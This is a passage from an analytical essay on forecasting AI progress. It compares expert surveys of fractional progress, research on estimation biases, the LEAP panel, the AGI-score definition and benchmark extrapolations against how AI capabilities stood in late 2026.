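Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found that neither seniority, measured from the start of the PhD, nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. Grace and colleagues found the same in 2023 for time in the field. If long experience had taught people that AI was further away than newcomers think, they should also have given later dates when asked directly. People with long and short careers seem to agree roughly about the future, and the gap between them appears only when somebody converts their estimates of the fraction completed into dates.

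None of this fully explains Hanson's figure of 372 years. His typical respondent said 5%, while the eight veterans of 2016 probably said two or three times that. The veterans came from machine learning and answered after neural networks had made rapid gains. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no respondent named in 2016.

### When later surveys repeated the question

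AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the fractional-progress question in the same words, under the heading "HLMI Outside view". Grace and colleagues also asked it in 2023, when the median answer implied that the respondent's area would reach human level in 2042, 19 years later.

The 2016 answers had implied a date of 2056, 40 years away. At the rate of progress those respondents described, the wait should have fallen to 33 years by 2023. It fell to 19, so the implied date moved fourteen years earlier, to 2042. A slip chart of a late project shows the opposite, with the expected finish date moving later.

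Some of this change again comes from the rule itself. The median respondent had worked in the area for six years in 2016 and five in 2023. If the typical answer had stayed at 13%, that difference alone would have cut the wait from 40 years to 33. For the wait to fall to 19 years, the typical answer had to rise to about 21%. So the reported fractions probably did go up, which is evidence against the idea that people report the same number whatever happens. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2016, though respondents from the original two conferences had similar opinions to the rest.

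In 2016, 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. The share was lower in 2022 (56%) and 2023 (60%), although the implied date had come closer. A respondent who joined the field in 2018 had seen rapid progress in both halves.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the anonymized answers, so anyone can check whether researchers with more time in the field reported a higher fraction, which would settle much of the argument about experience. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that she had run the survey a fourth time, in 2024, and that the results were still to come.

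### How the answers look in late 2026

Assuming a steady rate also gives a figure for today, which we can compare with what AI systems do, while we can't yet check a date like 2392. Cardie's 20% in twenty years is one percentage point a year, so language processing should have been 33% of the way to human level by 2026.

| Area | Answer | Implied figure for 2026 | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
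| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% | Far too low |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% | Far too low |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 9% | Too low |
| Constraint reasoning (Rossi, 2015) | 10% | 16% | Probably too low |
| Explanation (Husfeldt, 2017) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.8% | Depends on what counts |
| Early vision in humans (Meese, 2014) | 5% | 8% | No fair comparison |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% | Too low, by an unknown amount |
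| Robotics (Legault, 2016) | 5% | 8% | Unclear |

The verdicts in the last column are judgments, and they are open to the same doubts as the fractions.

#### Language

Researchers' answers were most clearly wrong about language. In 2014, Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Today's language models answer difficult questions in most subjects, translate between major languages and write essays better than most people do. Researchers were still underestimating progress in language in 2022. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that survey respondents that year had placed several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months.

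Hardly anyone would now put progress on language at 33%, let alone 15%, though people can still argue about whether it has reached 100%. In METR's tests, for example, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cardie's and Kautz's estimates of past progress may have been reasonable even though extrapolating from them failed. If the field was at Cardie's 20% in 2013 and is close to 100% now, it covered about 80 points in 13 years, or six a year, compared with one a year before. Starting from Kautz's 10% in 2016, it would have had to cover nine points a year, 18 times the earlier speed. Kautz had also told Hanson that progress had noticeably accelerated in the previous five years, which was a reason to doubt any date extrapolated linearly from his answer.

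#### Vision

Hanson's list has no entry for computer vision. Meese studies how people see, which is a different science, and the 5% estimate refers to progress toward understanding human vision. The fact that machines now recognize objects well doesn't count against that estimate.

The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference is a better marker. The program wrote sentences about short videos, and human judges rated 26.7% of them true and 7.9% relevant to the main event in the video. Today's commercial models describe ordinary videos in fluent, mostly accurate prose. Anyone extrapolating from progress up to 2012 would have expected this to take a very long time.

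The 2016 respondents included people in computer vision and image processing, but AI Impacts published no separate median for them. The median for narrow areas, 2064, already looks late for recognizing objects in pictures. It is harder to tell whether it is late for seeing a street as a driver does. The Waymo cars that drove into a freeway construction closure failed at a task that combines seeing with judgment, and the survey question doesn't specify whether computer vision includes that judgment.

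#### Robotic grasping

Dollar's estimate of under 1% has held up better than the estimates for language. Robots pick parcels in warehouses and fold clothes in demonstrations, but they can't yet handle an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a person can. But Dollar's rate implies barely half a percentage point of progress since 2014, and robots have clearly improved by more than that. Dollar too reported noticeable acceleration, so the implied date of after 3994 was never Dollar's forecast.

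Judging how far robots still have to go is as hard now as it was in 2014. Someone who compares them to human hands might say they are 10% of the way there, while someone who only needs them to work in a warehouse might say 90%.

#### Reasoning

"Reasoning" covers several of Hanson's areas, and progress has varied among them. The strongest evidence of progress comes from mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought machines would need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human input. Three years later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof with the proof checker Lean in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A mathematician took part, so the proof may not meet the survey's wording, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that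 machine reasoning had covered only a tenth of the distance.

Mathematical proof is an unusually favorable case because a computer can check the answer. Mitchell was talking about analogy, the ability to see that two different situations share a structure. A commenter on Hanson's post estimated the later progress in that field at less than 15%, citing techniques that predate today's language models. Those models now handle many analogy problems easily, so 9% looks too low, but there is no agreed test of when a machine understands an analogy as people do.

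How much progress there has been in Husfeldt's area, explanations that people can understand, depends even more on the definition. Language models now explain topics clearly on request, so if that is the goal, an estimate of under 0.8% is far too low. There may have been much less progress toward systems that explain the real reasons for their own decisions. When the 2023 survey asked whether users would be able to know those reasons by 2028, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not.

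#### Where hindsight is unfair

Someone in 2026 could judge these answers too harshly or too leniently, because standards rise as machines improve. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each solved problem, from image recognition to the bar exam, expands people's idea of what human-level AI involves, so the goal moves further away. A judge who uses today's idea of human-level language will view Cardie's 20% more favorably than one who uses the idea of 1993. Hanson wanted the older standard, but he added this to his post only in October 2013, after collecting his first answers. He didn't say whether he had made this clear to the people who gave them.

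The areas may also have been the wrong things to measure. Researchers in knowledge representation tried to write down facts and rules in a form that a computer could reason with. Shanahan's 10% may still be a fair estimate of how close that approach is to matching human knowledge, but language models learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text. An expert can judge a field's progress correctly and still give a useless forecast if people outside the field solve its problem by another method.

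## How the wording of the question and later checks change the answer

People's answers about time and progress also depend on how the question is asked. Psychologists and software researchers have measured this on tasks that ended within days or months, which let them compare the answers with the outcomes.

The best-known finding is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. It is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students close to finishing an honors thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished within two semesters had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged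 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met them.

Students who predicted later dates for finishing their theses did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, even though about 70% of the students missed their predicted dates. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. About 74% of the students' thoughts were about how the work ahead would go, and 7% were about past projects. When the students explained one of their own earlier delays, they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that occasion.

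Kiewel's percent-complete formula depends on a prediction of this kind, since the developer has to estimate the hours remaining.

### Asking "how much" instead of "how long"

In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik gave 54 people at a web-development company the description of a small system with eight required features. One group estimated how many work-hours the whole system would take. The other group first estimated how many features the company could deliver in a first week of 30 work-hours, then how many more hours the rest would take. The median total was 220 hours in the first group and 85 in the second.

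Nobody in the experiment built the system, so we don't know how many hours it would have taken. But 46 outsourcing companies had earlier priced almost the same specification as ordinary paid work, and their median estimate was 190 hours, which makes 85 hours look far too low. A repeat with other professionals gave medians of 200 and 120 hours, a difference in the same direction but not statistically significant.

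The length of the period people are asked about also affects their answers. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked philosophy students how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand. Before giving a total, some students estimated how many pages the friend would finish in the first half hour, and others how many in the first two hours.

| Period offered | Pages expected in it (median) | Time for 24 pages at that pace | Total the students gave (median) |
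|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 4 | 3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Two hours | 8 | 6 hours | 7 hours |

The students expected only twice as many pages in a period four times as long. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik think the main cause is anchoring, in which people start from a given number and adjust it too little.

A fractional-progress question has the same form. It asks how much of the distance a field covered in a fixed period, such as the years a researcher has worked in it, and the analyst then works out the total time. If researchers' answers grew as slowly as the page counts did, someone who would say 10% for the last five years would say 20% for the last twenty, and the linear rule would give totals of 50 and 100 years for the same field. This would help explain why researchers with short and long careers seem to have reported about the same fraction.

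The comparison is imperfect because the software question is about future work and the fractional question is about past progress. Someone judging past progress has no plan to be optimistic about, and Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik recommend asking how much effort similar tasks took before. The period named in the fractional question could still affect the answers. A survey could easily test this by asking each researcher about both the last five years and the last twenty.

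### Ranges, and whether feedback widens them

Asking for a range instead of a single number can still produce overconfident estimates. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, searched more than 100 software projects and found three whose planners had set a minimum and maximum effort for each activity and then recorded the actual effort in the same categories. The planners had meant it to be very unlikely that the effort would fall outside the ranges, but it fell inside for only 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities in the three projects.

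In an experiment, the same researchers asked twenty professionals to estimate the hours needed for a project that had taken about 2,400, and to give ranges they were 90% sure of. Two of the twenty ranges included 2,400. Both came from engagement managers, who handle contracts and customers, rather than from the developers or project managers, who knew more about the technical work.

People may ignore the confidence level they are given. Jørgensen and colleagues split 105 programming students into four groups and asked each group for ranges at only one confidence level (50%, 75%, 90% or 99%). The four groups gave ranges of nearly the same width. If the 50% ranges were right, the 99% ranges should have been almost four times as wide. A student asked for ranges at two levels would probably have made them differ. One developer said in an interview that a very wide range would look like incompetence.

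In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen tested whether people get better at judging the accuracy of their estimates when they see their results. Five student developers each completed between 14 and 18 small programming tasks in a week. Before each task they estimated the effort and the chance that the actual effort would come within 10% of the estimate, and afterwards they compared the estimate with the actual effort. On the first five tasks they gave an average chance of 50%, but 16% of the estimates were that accurate. On the last five they gave an average chance of 43%, and 8% were that accurate.

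Ten professionals then did five larger tasks on a single system. Their estimates were within 10% of the actual value for 7% of the first three tasks and 35% of the last two. Their confidence, already too high, rose slightly from 56% to 62%. Gruschke and Jørgensen conclude that the professionals had learned more about the system but not how uncertain they should be.

The three students who improved tended to use an explicit rule, such as comparing the next guess with their success rate so far, while the other two relied mostly on intuition. Some developers counted a near miss as a success and set aside a very large overrun as exceptional.

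These conditions were good for learning because the tasks were similar and the results came within hours. Someone forecasting when general AI will arrive gets no result until it does.

### The same effects in surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording in their 2023 survey. They asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The table gives medians of the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

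| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years is the chance 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation)? | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing gave a date 20 years away. Those asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years said 30%, and their estimates reached 50% only at 40 years. Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so the wording alone doubled the estimated time to a 50% chance.

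The gap between the even-odds dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation (2116) is larger still. It was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. Unlike those asked about HLMI, respondents asked about full automation first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

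Picturing hard jobs one by one may make the remaining work look larger. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik describe a similar result about causes of death. When people judged the likelihood of death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to more than the estimate for natural causes as a whole.

The headline date therefore depends on which of the two questions is used. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey quoted the HLMI date far more often than the other, and preferred to combine the two questions, which gives a median date of 2073. That figure also depends on taking medians across respondents instead of averaging their probabilities, a choice in which Adamczewski has very low confidence. The disagreement between respondents is larger than the effect of any of these adjustments. The middle half of respondents gave full automation, in either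 wording, between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048.

An extreme case comes from an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% when they wrote a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they wrote odds after seeing examples of unlikely events such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, may be less easily swayed.

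### Dates that move between surveys

The even-odds date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later, it moved by 13 years, to 2047, and the date for full automation moved by 48 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The dates for nearer milestones also moved, but only by a year on average across 32 tasks, so the long-range dates were evidently much more sensitive to a year's news.

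The wider pool of respondents in 2023 probably did not cause the shift, since the newcomers answered much like the rest. Confirming this would require asking the same people twice.

*Forecasting AI Progress* followed up in 2019 with all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 could be matched to usable earlier answers. In 2016, those 49 had collectively given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. Three years later they gave 2076, so the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant. A new sample in 2019, answering a slightly easier definition, gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 the paper calculated for all the 2016 respondents.

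The 2019 researchers as a whole expected some nearer milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, such as an AI writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059. A researcher could apparently see rapid progress on particular tasks without changing their forecast for general AI.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel in 2025 to track such changes. Its main early report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), describes monthly surveys of experts and the public. The second round surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

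One question in the first round described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the question for two reasons.

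The critic's first objection was that the choices would pull the answers upward by labeling so much progress "slow." No scenario described a standstill. Even in the slow one, AI completed about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loaded dishwashers.

The second criticism concerned what the numbers meant. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what share of votes that scenario would get. Suppose one panelist is certain the panel will split, with 23% choosing the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although only the second panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The critic compared this to an election forecast, in which a predicted 55% share of the vote can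 mean a much higher chance of winning.

One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said panelists had to choose the best match, so someone who expected a standstill could still choose "slow". The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other questions covered the extremes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author first defended presenting the results as probabilities with a "best matching" qualifier, but by December 2 the institute had reworded them as predicted votes.

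The critic was right about vote shares, and the institute conceded the point by changing its wording. Nobody asked a comparable group about a different set of scenarios, so it is unknown whether the choice of scenarios biased the answers. The institute's later question about AGI avoids the confusion over votes by asking for the chance that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists.

The institute's summaries drew another complaint in February 2026, when Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that a blog post made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest here.

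### How the dated milestones have fared

Some of these forecasts can now be checked. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help each at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Today's coding agents can do work of this kind, so those forecasts have held up.

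The forecasts about mathematics did much worse. Respondents expected an AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. Trusting that order meant expecting decades of warning, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026.

Whether that counts as a miss again depends on the wording. The proof may not qualify under the 2023 question because Alpöge had a part in it. But in the panel's second round, in the summer of 2025, the question was how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" such a problem, and the proof plainly meets that standard.

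So far, forecasts about physical work have not been wrong by this much. Respondents expected machines to fold laundry within ten years, and today's demonstrations fit that schedule reasonably well.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd's own forecast from March 2025. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

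An earlier check, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found no such gap between the groups. It covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two results can both be right, because the tournament also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war.

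### Asking a fixed panel again

When the same people answer the same question again, any change in the result comes from people changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-round question for the first time in spring 2026. Its panel is much larger than the 2019 group of 49 people, but it also has difficulty keeping its members. Only 14% of the 2016 respondents could be matched in 2019, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

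Asking a panel repeatedly can't remove a bias that all its members share, but it does let researchers score the panel's accuracy, because the panel also answers questions that resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to know whether people who are accurate over a short period are also accurate over a longer one. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, questions that resolve in 2030 should help answer that. Until then, a good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead is a weak reason to trust someone's date for AGI.

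### Asking for speed as well as distance

Surveys have usually asked only whether progress was faster in the first or second half of a period, which doesn't show how much faster. The AI Futures Project measures the size of the difference by comparing actual progress with its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted what AI systems would do in each period through the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. A year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

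A measured speed is easier to correct than a fraction complete, since new data arrive every few months. These data can also shift the forecast abruptly. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that AI would replace the best human researchers at an AI company before 2029. All its authors now thought this would probably happen in 2027.

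The two measurements are compatible, because one concerns AI's results so far and the other concerns how much AI now contributes to research. But a single study of one company moved the forecast by a year or more, and METR's own range for the speed-up was wide. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

### Having someone else check

Independent checkers seem to have helped organization Y, whose cost forecasts converged on the true values. Telling forecasters that someone will check them appears to do less. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues told half the students that the purpose was to compare their predictions with the results, and those students were just as late as the others.

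Having an outsider make the forecast changes it. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish an assignment. The observers paid more attention to the students' past record and expected them to take longer than they did. In Todd's scores, the public and superforecasters similarly expected AI to arrive later than it did, while company leaders expected it slightly too early. An outsider's caution improves the forecast for a project that is running late and worsens it for one that is running early.

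Outsiders can also check the survey without judging AI's progress. The forum critic did this and found that the institute had reported votes as probabilities.

### Correcting by how similar projects turned out

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, finds out how their results compared with their forecasts, and corrects the new forecast accordingly. Kahneman and Tversky had already distinguished this outside view from the inside view, in which people work through the steps of the project at hand.

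The thesis students, a simple reference class, took on average 1.64 times as long as they predicted, so a student who now predicts 30 days should expect about 49. This corrects the average error, but the estimate for any one student may still be off by weeks.

Buehler and colleagues tested a version of this remedy on 123 students with a computer assignment that took about an hour and had a deadline of one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this and then described how the same thing could happen again.

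| Preparation | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss, early or late | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering the past had almost no effect on students' predictions until they connected it with the task. Making that connection removed the bias toward early predictions, but the typical error stayed the same size because predictions were now too late as often as too early.

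A forecast based on a reference class can also be wrong, even when the class is as close as a student's own earlier assignments. The students recalled finishing those about 1.3 days before the deadline. For students with two weeks, that record implied taking 12.7 days, but they took 9.1, so a forecast that applied it mechanically would have been too pessimistic.

It is hard to choose a class of past cases to compare with general AI. Buehler and colleagues note that past cases often seem too different from one another to compare. Large scientific projects are one candidate, but they differ widely in how well they keep to schedule. ITER is still unfinished, and its official starting date has moved from 2025 to 2034, while the genome project finished slightly ahead of the target set in 1998. Open mathematical conjectures are another candidate, but AI has just changed how quickly people settle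 them. Grace and colleagues list published models of AI timelines whose median dates run from 2052 to after 3000. One model with a median after 2100 draws partly on how often other ambitious research efforts have succeeded.

Forecasters' own earlier predictions about AI are a closer reference class, and Todd's rule for company leaders uses them to correct new forecasts. Applied to Brockman's April 2026 statement that AGI was a couple of years away, the rule gives two to six years, or 2028 to 2032. Todd based the rule on forecasts of about six months, so using it here is a stretch. It also assumes that the definition of AGI doesn't change, but Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived.

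## Scores that claim to measure how far AI has come

Researchers can also test AI systems instead of surveying people about how far AI has come. A test score doesn't depend on the wording of survey questions, and anyone can rerun the test a year later. But a score out of 100% is still a percent-complete figure, so someone has to decide what counts as 100%.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure progress toward general AI as a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods.

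To list what such an adult can do, they turned to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over many decades from the statistics of human ability tests. It divides thinking into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points out of 100, and divided those points among narrower skills. They describe tasks for each skill, give examples, and leave the grading to people, who try the tasks on a model and award full, partial or no credit. They gave these scores:

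| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
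| Memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The tasks are mostly easy for people. One planning question asks for a 14-day trip to three cities when only certain direct flights are available, and one memory question asks what the user discussed with someone the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills, and they say their score doesn't directly predict automation. The score therefore measures progress toward a narrower goal than HLMI, which covers every task that workers do.

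The method resembles ITER's, whose members also agreed on a value for each task and added up the values of the finished ones. Both methods can give a total above 50% while essential work remains. ITER had reached 50.9% in 2017, when workers had barely begun to assemble the reactor. GPT-5 scored 57% with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

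### The same model with other weights

Some of the point values look arbitrary. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while transcribing speech is worth four.

Hendrycks and colleagues published the score for every skill, so anyone can recalculate the totals with different weights. For example, knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning could count for 80% of the total, because most office work depends on them. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for those four abilities (90%) and 21 of the 60 points for the other six (35%), so its total would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 35% = 79%.

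The table gives the totals for several sets of weights. The last column applies the linear rule to the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Date of 100% at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published: 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Hearing and speed left out, the other eight equal | 30% | 60% | Late 2028 |
| All 47 narrower skills equal | 27% | 54% | Late 2029 |
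| 20% for memory storage, the other nine equal | 24% | 51% | Early 2030 |
| 80% for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 39% | 79% | November 2026 |
| 80% for vision and the three kinds of memory | 19% | 39% | End of 2032 |

Small changes to the weights move GPT-5's score by a few points, and large changes move it anywhere from 39% to 79%. The implied date moves by six years. None of these dates accounts for the lack of progress on memory storage, which stayed at zero and at that rate would never reach 10 points.

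The total also depends on the choice to add up the points. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its performance. If each model were scored by its weakest ability instead, both would have scored 0%.

### Critics and the defense

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates several definitions of AGI against common criteria. It gives high marks for breadth to the one that takes its list of abilities from psychology, because psychologists had settled that list before anyone applied it to AI. A developer therefore can't drop an ability after seeing its model fail. But people adapted the tests to machines and chose the weights later, so those choices aren't independent in the same way.

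The theory therefore supports the list more than the percentage. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in machines has largely ignored psychologists' existing definition. Psychologists derive general intelligence from how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together, so the data determine how much each test counts. Hendrycks and colleagues instead chose equal weights to prioritize breadth.

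"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable and that its total score "could be misleading". Its example is a system that scores 90% overall but can't store memories, which would be like a person with amnesia. The paper recommends publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total, which it includes for convenience.

They also defend letting people do the grading. Developers can train a model on a fixed set of questions, but with a list of abilities, graders can change the questions and use the best tests available at the time. Different graders may then give different scores, and readers can decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable. This is a fair defense of the method as a way to find out what a model can't do, but the total still involves a good deal of human judgment.

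As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely score higher, though it is hard to know by how much. The paper's on-the-spot reasoning category includes ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the latest version. Even full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would add only three points to GPT-5's total.

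Memory storage is worth ten points, and the score depends on what a grader accepts as memory. Many AI agents now keep notes in files and read them later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a similar method, in which a model searches documents to make up for poor memory, as a workaround that hides the weakness. A grader who took the same view of notes would give them no credit, while one who cared only whether the model remembers yesterday's conversation might give most of the ten points.

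When Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus, one of the authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and consulting firm Forrester, Marcus now relies on a different list, ten requirements named in a bet. Forrester thinks several of them are closer to superintelligence than to AGI and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts.

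Researchers at Google DeepMind defined levels instead of using weights. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that an AI is "competent" when it beats half of skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" when it beats 90% of them. The researchers' 2025 update placed AI at the level below competent. Like NASA's readiness levels, these levels are in order but the distances between them aren't defined, so they can't give a date by themselves.

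### Two benchmarks as tests of extrapolation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so its total is known. Scores on some benchmarks have risen from nearly 0% to a high level within about a year, so the scores that extrapolation would have predicted can be compared with the actual ones.

#### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer show which model is better.

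At 5%, the linear rule estimates the time remaining as 19 times the time spent so far. GPT-4 came out 28 months before Tier 4 launched. Counting from GPT-4's release, the rule would have predicted another 44 years, but it took 14 months. For the rule to have been right, AI would have had to start on such problems about three weeks before Tier 4 launched.

#### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as drawing floor plans, designing products and animating advertisements. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a score of 15.8% for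 Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

The score rose by 38.8 points in the 13 months between the first and last scores, an average of 3.0 points a month. At that rate, it would rise another 48.7 points, to 90%, in 16 months, around March 2028.

Scores on a test can't rise in a straight line forever, because they can't go above 100%. Many follow an S-shaped curve instead, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the top. The usual choice is the logistic curve, on which the odds, the share of tasks passed divided by the share failed, grow by the same factor every month:

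- In October 2025 the odds were 2.5 / 97.5 = 0.026.
- In November 2026 they were 41.3 / 58.7 = 0.70, or 27 times higher. This means they doubled about every 2.7 months.
- At 90% the odds are 90 / 10 = 9, which is 12.8 times higher again, or 3.7 more doublings.
- At 2.7 months each, those doublings take 10 months, until about September 2027.

The mid-2026 score of 15.8% gives a rough check on which curve is better. Fitted to only that score and the first one, a straight line would have forecast 24% for November and a logistic curve 39%. The actual score was 41.3%. This favors the logistic curve, but it is one check on one benchmark, and nobody has yet seen whether the scores slow down near the top, as a logistic curve would.

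The result also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. In the table where Anthropic published the 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, so without Fable 5.2 the best score would have been about half as high.

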